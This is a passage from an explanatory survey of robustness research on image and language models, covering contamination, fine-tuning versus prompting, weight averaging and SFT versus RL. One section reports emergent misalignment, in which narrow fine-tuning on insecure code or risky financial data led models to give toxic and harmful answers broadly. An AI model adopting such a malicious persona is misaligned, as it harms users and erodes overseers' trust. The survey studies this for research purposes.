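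With this baseline, the average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to zero, and that of the YFCC models from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also fit much better. For a mixture of ImageNet and LAION models, ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, and the two accuracies together accounted for 98%. On ImageNet-R, some CLIP models that other researchers had trained on a full LAION collection were still 7.5 points above the plane, compared with almost 40 points above the old baseline.

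Under the new measurement, CLIP no longer appears to transfer its skill to new data unusually well for a model with its accuracy on its own kind of data. It still classifies the same sketches correctly, so a user who needs to recognise drawings should still prefer it. The measurement does not show that CLIP's advantage comes only from having trained on similar images. Better general features would also raise accuracy on the LAION test, so the new baseline would account for them too. LAION also contains many renditions, so controlling for accuracy on a LAION test probably controls for some skill with renditions. Shi and colleagues doubted whether the standard out-of-domain tests were still out-of-domain for models trained on so much data, and their method works only when researchers know what every model trained on.

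### What sets the relation between losses in language models

Researchers can't repeat these experiments directly on language models, because they have no clean division of text like the one between photographs and drawings. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) instead compared how different corpora affect the relation between a model's performance on general text and on particular tasks. They measured performance by *loss*, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct text. For task questions, they counted only the loss on the correct answer.

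As a model trains, its losses on two datasets fall together along a curve:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$L_x$ might be the loss on ordinary web pages and $L_y$ the loss on exam questions. $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that training on the given corpus could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve. The curve plays the same role as the line relating the two accuracies in earlier work. Longer training moves a model along the curve, but a change that affects how well general skill carries over to exam questions should produce a new curve.

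Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during model training, and varied one factor at a time where they could. Changing the pre-training corpus shifted the curve substantially, but changing the network's design barely moved it, even when they replaced Llama, a transformer like GPT-3, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. The optimiser settings, the length of text a model can process at once and model size also had almost no effect on the curve, though greater size still helps a model reach a lower loss.

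The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. Each cell gives the loss for Llama and then for Mamba.

| Pre-training corpus | General text, average of five corpora | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58, 3.63 | 2.24, 2.14 | 3.02, 3.01 | 4.04, 3.88 |
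| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41, 3.41 | 4.46, 4.51 | 3.26, 3.23 | 4.68, 4.70 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58, 3.61 | 5.33, 5.04 | 2.95, 2.94 | 4.78, 4.75 |

The two designs have similar losses in every row, but losses differ greatly between corpora on some tasks. The Pile, deliberately assembled from diverse sources, has the lowest loss on general text but a much higher loss than FineWeb-Edu on exam questions. C4 has the highest loss on exam questions and the lowest on everyday events. The Pile's results suggest that variety alone does not make a model better at everything. Performance seems to depend more on whether the corpus covers material relevant to the task, with educational pages helping on exams, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not measure how similar each corpus was to each task.

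The result fits the earlier comparison of RoBERTa with BERT, in which more varied pre-training text seemed to matter more than size. It also has the same weakness, because whole corpora differ in many ways. The researchers trained only small models themselves, and they had no pairs of tests that differed only in domain. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. One Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, although its loss there followed the curve.

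### From a list of known tasks to a general procedure

The evidence so far favours coverage, at least of a style or type of text. The best case for extrapolation comes from a much simpler setting, in which researchers know exactly which tasks a network has trained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems instead of text.

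Each task is a hidden list of weights $w$. In each prompt, the network gets several examples, each with an input $x_k$ and an answer $y_k = w \cdot x_k + \text{noise}$, and has to predict the answer for a new input. This is in-context learning, since the network has to work out $w$ from the prompt. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ tasks from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and every training prompt used one of them.

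A network could solve these prompts in two ways. It could in effect store the $M$ training tasks, check how well each fits the examples, and average them, giving more weight to those that fit better:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, e^{-r_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-r_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_k (y_k - w_i \cdot x_k)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $r_i$ is the squared error of task $i$ on the examples. Or the network could ignore the list and calculate the weights from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

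$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

$X$ contains the example inputs, $y$ contains their answers, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the best method if the task could be any draw from the Gaussian distribution with variance 1 for each weight.

A minimal example has a single weight, noise of variance 1, and a training list containing only the weights 1 and −1. A new task has weight 2, with the examples $x=1, y=2$ and $x=2, y=4$. The squared error is 5 for the weight 1 and 45 for the weight −1, so the list method's estimate is very close to 1. For $x=3$ it predicts about 3, when the right answer is 6, and more examples won't help because 2 isn't on the list. Ridge regression estimates the weight as $10/6 \approx 1.67$ and predicts 5. With more examples, its prediction approaches 6.

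The list method has the lowest expected error of any method on the training tasks. When $M$ was small, the transformers behaved like the list method and failed on new tasks. Once $M$ passed a threshold, their predictions came close to those of ridge regression, and they solved new tasks about as well. They therefore generalised by learning a solution that was worse than the list method on the training tasks. One plausible reason is that a single procedure is easier for a network of fixed size to learn than a very long list.

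This is extrapolation in the sense that the new weights appeared nowhere in training, but all the tasks were linear, and the new ones came from the same Gaussian distribution as the old. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function families. The networks could identify the family from the examples in a prompt and learn a new function within it almost as well as possible. Their predictions got worse on functions outside the training families, including combinations of functions from two families. The researchers concluded that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the pre-training data than on a fundamental ability to generalise.

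The two results are compatible. Diversity within a family taught the networks a procedure for that family, but training on two families did not teach them to combine the two. CLIP apparently did combine object and style when given sketches of unfamiliar objects, perhaps because the web contains very many combinations of the two. A review model might, like these networks, learn a procedure for judging reviews of any product without getting better at judging contracts. Nobody can convert the threshold for $M$ into an amount of text, though, because natural language isn't divided into countable tasks.

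### Contamination by copies and by equivalent problems

The crudest form of coverage is training data that contain the test itself. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models had trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of how well models repair real software.

Copies of a test in the training data can have a large effect on scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pre-trained dozens of language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. The paper estimated by extrapolation that a single copy could bring the loss on the test below the lowest level that any amount of clean training would reach. Further training on fresh text reduced the advantage from the copies. These models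 are tiny by current standards, but the trend is worrying because the larger ones gained more from the same number of copies.

Developers usually look for copies of test problems in training data by searching for long runs of identical words, which misses reworded problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such problems in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its data. They searched all the data used after pre-training and a 1% sample of the pre-training text. For each test problem, they retrieved the most similar training items and had another language model judge whether any was a *semantic duplicate*, meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem.

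They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, and for 76% of the programming-competition problems in their CodeForces test. None of the standard decontamination methods they tried would have caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the Olmo data, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds because the test includes common tasks, such as flattening a nested list, and a broad corpus would almost inevitably contain equivalent problems.

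Spiesberger and colleagues then tested what the duplicates do. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a benchmark's problems and tested it on the other half, as well as on a related benchmark:

| Benchmark | Unseen half, before and after | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0%, 86.2% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9%, 36.2% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, 49.3% |
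| MBPP (Python problems) | 46.4%, 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, 67.0% |

The table gives one kind of rewording per benchmark. Other kinds had similar effects on MuSR, and one lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic to about 28%.

Olmo 3 improved by 20 points on MuSR problems whose duplicates it had not trained on, but hardly at all on TrueDetective, a set of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*. It falls between coverage and extrapolation, because the model had learned more than individual answers but nothing that visibly helped on another benchmark. They acknowledge that the evidence from TrueDetective is weak, because Olmo 3 scored near chance there and may have been unable to show any improvement. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the worked answers used in the fine-tuning, so part of the MuSR gain may come from imitating its reasoning on this type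 of story. Training on reworded MBPP problems, however, helped more on HumanEval, another Python test, than on the unseen half of MBPP.

They also tried a lower dose, based on their estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. After ten passes through 10,000 examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR problems than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The dose is realistic for each problem, but the duplicates together made up 5% of the data, and Spiesberger and colleagues had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the parts of the Olmo data they searched. The experiment shows how much such duplicates could inflate a score, but their actual effect on MuSR scores may be smaller.

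Better data can help even when it contains no long verbatim copies of benchmark items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tested rules for choosing a fifth of a large open web corpus to train on. The researchers removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark item (0.13% of the corpus) and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained. The paper's own rule still did better than random selection. This rules out long verbatim copies as the cause of the gain, but not semantic duplicates, which a 13-word search seldom finds.

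### How far the image results apply to text

In both the image and text experiments, the training data affected robustness more than the network's design did, but the size of the benefit from broad data differed. CLIP's accuracy on sketches was about 30 points above the prediction from ImageNet models, while fine-tuned language models mostly performed about as well out of domain as their in-domain accuracy predicted. The kind of shift may explain some of this difference. A sketch lacks the colour and texture of a photograph, whereas a restaurant review shares most of its words and grammar with a film review. A model trained only on film reviews can therefore apply more of what it learned to the new domain, which leaves less room for broad data to help.

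Mayilvahanan and colleagues expected their result on renditions to hold for other domains wherever a classifier could separate them. That condition is hard to meet for text. If researchers removed all restaurant reviews from a corpus, opinions about food would remain in novels, travel guides and forum posts, and removing those too would take out much of what a model needs to understand ordinary English. Researchers can at least run such a test on the open corpora behind Olmo 3 and the filtering experiments, by searching the data, deleting a type of text and training again.

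Which explanation is right hardly matters to a company with restaurant reviews, because the web is full of similar reviews. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own project, noting that developers may reasonably try to include all common tasks in the training data instead of hoping that models generalise beyond it. The answer matters more to a hospital whose staff write notes in their own abbreviations and never publish them. If the model's robustness comes mainly from training on similar text, its good results on public medical text may not carry over to those notes.

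## Why prompting keeps robustness that fine-tuning can lose

Adapting a model to a task can undo some of the robustness it gained from broad pre-training. On reading comprehension, for example, Awadalla and colleagues found that prompted models had higher effective robustness than fully fine-tuned ones.

Suppose the company from the earlier examples has 20,000 labelled film reviews. If it fine-tunes a model on them, each training step changes the weights to lower the error on film reviews. The word "unpredictable" nearly always signals praise in those reviews, so the model learns to rely on it, even if it already had a better way to recognise praise. If the company instead puts eight reviews into a prompt, the weights don't change. Eight reviews can't teach the model that "unpredictable" nearly always signals praise, because the word may not occur in them at all. The model has to rely on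 what it learned about opinions from its pre-training text, where the word appears as both praise and criticism. However, the prompted model is less accurate on film reviews, because eight examples also contain little of what is useful for judging them.

This explanation covers only shortcuts in the task data. A prompted model keeps any shortcuts that are widespread in the pre-training text, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced GPT-3.

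A prompt can also introduce shortcuts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts in which copying the answer from a nearby example and combining information from the whole prompt gave different answers. About a third of the models favoured the copied answer and a few favoured neither. The rest favoured the answer based on the whole prompt, and these models tended to be more accurate. Superficial details matter too. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed grammar rules. In-context learning was more sensitive than fine-tuning to which tokens a language used, even when the rules were the same. Two prompts that look equivalent to a person can therefore give different accuracy, although rewriting a prompt costs much less than retraining a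 model.

### Linear probing against full fine-tuning

The shortcut explanation gives little detail about what happens inside the network. Working with image models, Kumar, Raghunathan, Liang and colleagues (2022) proposed a more specific mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A pre-trained network turns a picture into *features*, a list of numbers that a final layer combines into an answer. Linear probing trains only the final layer, while full fine-tuning also changes the features. Kumar and colleagues compared both with a two-step method, LP-FT, which first trains the final layer alone and then fine-tunes the whole network from there.

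The table gives their average accuracies, with three of the ten shifts shown separately.

| | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, average of 6 datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Out-of-domain, average of 10 tests | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet: from sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| STL: from CIFAR-10 to another set of small pictures | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
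| CIFAR-10.1: a close reconstruction of the CIFAR-10 test | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Full fine-tuning scored about two points higher than linear probing in-domain and about seven points lower out of domain. It did better out of domain on only two tests, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which both closely copy the original test set. When the new data closely resemble the training data, features that fit the training data better evidently help on both.

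The out-of-domain gap is largest on DomainNet, but full fine-tuning also did worse than linear probing in-domain there (84.5% against 89.4%), so it isn't a clean example of a trade-off. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 pictures may have been too small. Without DomainNet, linear probing is still ahead out of domain by an average of 5.0 points.

### A worked example of feature distortion

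The final layer usually starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor. Full fine-tuning corrects them by changing the final layer and the features at the same time. The features change only in directions where the training data vary, but the final layer applies to every input, so it ends up fitting the changed features and not the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

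A model with three weights is enough to show the effect:

$$\hat{y} = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2), \qquad \text{with the correct answer } y = x_1 + x_2$$

Let $x_1$ be the amount of praise for the acting in a review and $x_2$ the amount of praise for the food. The weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ combine $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the feature, and $v$ is the final layer. Pre-training on all kinds of reviews has set $b_1$ and $b_2$ to their correct value of 1, and $v$ starts at 0.5. The company trains on film reviews, which never mention food, so $x_2$ is always 0.

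Linear probing changes only $v$. The training error is zero when $v = 1$, and the model then predicts $x_1 + x_2$, which is also correct for restaurant reviews.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights that affect the training error. For a film review with $x_1 = 1$, the squared error is $(v b_1 - 1)^2$. Training in very small steps (*gradient flow*) changes the weights at these rates:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(v b_1 - 1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(v b_1 - 1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

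The last rate is zero because $b_2$ is always multiplied by $x_2 = 0$. Multiplying the first rate by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same number, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow equally fast and their difference never changes. At the start it is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. Training ends when the model is right on film reviews, which means $v b_1 = 1$. Together these conditions give

$$v^2 - \frac{1}{v^2} = -0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 0.83,\quad b_1 \approx 1.20$$

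The fine-tuned model predicts $x_1 + 0.83\,x_2$. It scores film reviews perfectly, but it gives only 2.5 to a restaurant review with three units of praise for the food. The company cannot discover this mistake from film reviews, however many it collects.

The starting value of the final layer determines the size of the error. Starting from $v = 0$, the same calculation ends at $v \approx 0.79$, which is worse. LP-FT helps because linear probing finds $v = 1$, where there is no training error left and fine-tuning changes nothing.

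Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version for networks with two linear layers. If the pre-trained features are perfect, linear probing makes no out-of-domain error, while fine-tuning from a random final layer makes some error throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. They checked this on real networks, choosing the stopping point and learning rate that did best on the out-of-domain test. Full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing.

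Linear probing's advantage depends on good pre-trained features. If pre-training had left $b_2$ at 1.2 instead of 1, linear probing would predict $x_1 + 1.2\,x_2$. Full fine-tuning would multiply 1.2 by 0.83 and get almost exactly the right answer by luck. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors can cancel, though they think it very unlikely. In their experiments, full fine-tuning could also beat linear probing out of domain when the pre-trained network had poorer features.

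They also measured how far the features moved during fine-tuning on a dataset of animal pictures. The average distance was 0.0188 for in-domain pictures and 0.0167 for out-of-domain ones. With LP-FT, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. These differences are in the predicted direction, but features for unfamiliar pictures moved almost nine-tenths as far as those for familiar ones, whereas in the worked example the weight for food doesn't change at all. Real pictures of different bears have much in common, so training on some of them changes the features of the others too. The example shows one cause of the lost accuracy, but there may be others.

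### How robustness rises and fades during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested image models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The effective robustness of pre-trained models generally rose to a peak and then faded. Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, the pre-trained models had lost their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on the artworks of ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in varied scenes.

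Both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy kept rising while effective robustness fell, so the final version is still the best choice for someone who only wants the most correct answers.

At the peak, the pre-trained models also made different mistakes from standard models. Every standard ImageNet model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the test pictures. The best of the effectively robust models classified 237 of these correctly, about a tenth. Andreassen and colleagues looked through all 237 and saw no pattern.

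Forgetting the pre-training task can't fully explain why effective robustness fades during fine-tuning. After a small network pre-trained on ImageNet learned CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not preserve any more effective robustness.

Andreassen and colleagues also tried keeping the final layer from pre-training when they fine-tuned, using ImageNet's categories for the CIFAR-10 pictures. This made no significant difference to the final robustness either. The result is some evidence that a random final layer isn't the only cause of the lost robustness, though the test was CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is small and Kumar's theory predicts little harm from fine-tuning.

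### Averaging the weights from before and after

CLIP provides a stronger test, because it can classify pictures from written prompts and so has a good final layer before any fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started from that layer and fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. They then averaged the weights from before and after:

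$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

They call the method WiSE-FT and recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the new domain. The last column of the table averages five tests, including the two shown separately.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | Five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
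| Only the final layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, half of each | 86.8% | 79.5% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by almost ten points but lowered accuracy on the shifted tests by almost five. A random final layer can't explain the drop, since the model started with a working one. Even the model with frozen features lost a little accuracy on the shifted tests, while gaining more than eight points on ImageNet. Its features can't have become distorted, so the new final layer must have learned something that works on ImageNet but not elsewhere, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

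Wortsman and colleagues recovered all the lost accuracy and more by averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. This is surprising because a network's output isn't a simple sum of its weights, and averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives one that does no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Researchers still don't fully understand why the average can beat both models. It is easier to explain when only the final layer changes, because averaging the models' weights is then the same as averaging their outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned one on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so each tended to have more influence on the average where it was more reliable.

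Averaging also makes the choice of learning rate less risky. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other could differ by as much as 8 points on the shifted tests. Someone with only ImageNet data can't tell which is better, and IRM's users had the same difficulty in DomainBed. With WiSE-FT, the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted tests largely disappeared, even at a learning rate that had done badly without it.

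The experiments covered only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) later applied the same weight averaging to language models fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. The goal was to combine the varied answers a model gives early in fine-tuning with the accuracy it reaches later. On competition problems, the averaged model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Weight averaging therefore works on language models too, although giving varied answers is different from being accurate on text from another source.

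Another approach is to change less of the network. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a talk on the same line of research as LP-FT, recommends training only selected parts, such as the embedding layer (which turns tokens into numbers) or a learned prefix added to the input. However, Awadalla and colleagues had found no robustness advantage for such methods on reading comprehension.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

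Feature distortion from a random final layer matters less for current language models, because developers usually fine-tune them to produce text with the same output layer used in pre-training. Fine-tuning could still generalise worse than prompting for other reasons. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning.

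One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington", the director of "A Journey Through Time". For half of them, the training text always puts the name before the description, and the model is tested on giving the name from the description. With all the training text in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, worse than guessing, because it had learned a shortcut. The training text included both orders for the other celebrities, so only their names followed a description in training, and the model chose those names every time, whatever the description was.

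The contrast was less extreme on the other datasets. Lampinen and colleagues replaced real words with invented ones, so that nothing in pre-training could help, and tested reversals such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Prompting still did better than fine-tuning. In a larger set of invented facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone got some reversals right. The other facts could help there, as knowing that eagles have wings supports the conclusion that eagles are birds. When the text gave only one fact about a category, prompting hardly helped.

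Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having a language model read the training text in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test, and better in many of the other tests. The weights can evidently store the reversed facts, so the earlier failure came from the original training text.

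Reversing facts is a different kind of generalisation from judging restaurant reviews after training on film reviews. A model with the facts in its prompt can read them, while the fine-tuned model has to recall them. The main experiments used only one model. In experiments on formal languages, fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on strings from the training distribution, and the two did equally well on strings from outside it. So an advantage for prompting on reversed facts doesn't imply an advantage on every kind of unfamiliar input.

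### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on changed rules

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods change the weights, so if changing the weights were enough to destroy robustness, both should destroy it.

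Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules changed after training. In one, the model has to combine the numbers on four playing cards arithmetically to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new values. In the other, the model has to find its way through city streets, using compass directions ("northeast") in training and relative ones ("slightly left") in the test. Each task had a text version and a picture version. Both methods started from the same Llama model with 11 billion parameters, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and used equal computing power. The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of single navigation steps that were right under the changed rules.

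| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In the navigation task, a model that had chosen the right step four times out of five almost completely lost the ability, probably because it kept answering with compass directions. More fine-tuning had in effect made it worse at following its prompt. RL improved every score, but the gain in the card game was only about three points, and the model still failed most of the time.

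Some of RL's advantage depended on letting the model try again with the checker's feedback added to the prompt. On the text version of the card game, RL added 6.0 points under the changed rules with ten such rounds, but only 0.5 with one. RL also failed completely without supervised fine-tuning beforehand, because the checker could not score the base model's rambling answers. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to a model that had had too much supervised fine-tuning, RL could not restore the lost performance.

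The paper's title became a slogan, and several groups have since challenged it. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reproduced the results on three tasks, but objected that the claim rested only on comparisons starting from the end of supervised fine-tuning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) pointed out that the experiments behind the slogan differed widely. Chu and colleagues, for instance, had not trained on long worked reasoning. Many comparisons had also tested whether a model kept its old abilities, which differs from testing whether it had learned something new that generalises.

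Other replies attribute the difference to data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reported that plain supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as RL, or better, when the training data are suitable. For models that work with both pictures and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposed filtering the supervised data to narrow the gap. The most direct test is *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen models. During RL a model produces a very large number of attempted answers, so an ordinary comparison gives RL far more material than supervised fine-tuning. When both methods had the same total budget of attempts, supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as RL. It generalised better than RL when its answers also came from a careful mixture of sources instead of a single larger model.

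Despite these replies, a company that fine-tunes on a modest set of answers, all written under one rule, may well get the collapse that Chu and colleagues saw. But the cause seems to be the narrow data more than the training method. RL may still have an advantage when good data are scarce. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* cites earlier studies in which models trained with RL stayed closer to the original model than those trained with SFT. One suggested reason is that RL trains a model on its own answers. An advantage from staying close would fit with WiSE-FT, where moving the weights halfway back towards their starting point restored the lost accuracy.

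### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the best-known case, a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for programming. It did not occur when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational material, so the apparent purpose of the answers mattered as well as the flawed code.

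The effect is not specific to code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial data, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. It appears even with a single rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on that can change a layer's weights in only one direction. Changing few weights therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

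Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model failed to carry a fact over to the same sentence in reverse, while Betley's models carried a bad habit over to almost everything. These results seem opposed, but the worked example with three weights is loosely consistent with both. Training on film reviews did not change the weight for food, so the model learned nothing specific about food. But it did change the shared final layer, which changed the score of every restaurant review.

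Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment also works through shared features inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that relate to the character the model adopts. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the character-related directions to a model without the harmful fine-tuning also made it misaligned. On this account, pre-training on broad text had already taught the model what a malicious character sounds like, and the narrow fine-tuning data made it adopt one.

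*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers still dispute why narrow data has this effect. The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions drew much worse answers than others, and they could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning. They also tried several training schedules, but found no convincing case where the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A developer who wants to know what fine-tuning has done to a model therefore has to test it on subjects outside the fine-tuning data and compare its answers with those it gave before.

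## What pre-training leaves unrepaired

Methods such as LP-FT and weight averaging protect what a model learned in pre-training. They can't help where the model learned nothing useful from pre-training, and they may not help where the task data are misleading. Larger models and broader pre-training data have removed some of the remaining failures and barely reduced others, depending on the cause.

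### Biases in the fine-tuning data

A model fine-tuned on film reviews can do poorly on restaurant reviews because the film reviews lack something, such as remarks about food, or because they contain a misleading pattern, such as "unpredictable" nearly always being praise. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argued that pre-training helps with missing material but not with misleading patterns.

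They call a shift *out-of-support* if the new data include inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training source. Night-time photographs are out-of-support for a model trained on daytime ones. A shift is *in-support* if every new input could have come from the training source, even if the proportions differ. Suppose 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A test set with those proportions reversed is in-support, because the training set already contained some outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

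Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, a linear classifier whose weights $w$ minimise

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\big(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x}\big)$$

where $x$ is a list of features and $y$ is 1 or −1. Suppose that all the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$, as film reviews do if the feature for food is always 0. The gradient of each term is a multiple of the input $x$, so gradient descent only ever moves the weights within $W$. Within $W$ the loss has a single lowest point, provided it has one at all, and training reaches it from any starting weights. The final weights are therefore

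$$\hat{w} = w^*_{W} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the initial weights that lies outside $W$, which training never changes. Pre-training changes only the initial weights, so it can affect how the classifier handles food but not how it handles anything that varies in the film reviews.

For example, a sentiment classifier might use three features. The first, the plain wording of a film review, indicates the right label 80% of the time. The second, whether the review says "unpredictable" or "predictable", indicates it 95% of the time. The third is praise or criticism of food. If positive and negative reviews are equally common and the first two features make their errors independently, the best weight for each of those two is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is how often the feature is right.

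| | Plain wording | "Unpredictable" | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after pre-training | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weights after pre-training and fine-tuning on film reviews | 1.39 | 2.94 | 2 |
| Weights after training on film reviews from zero | 1.39 | 2.94 | 0 |

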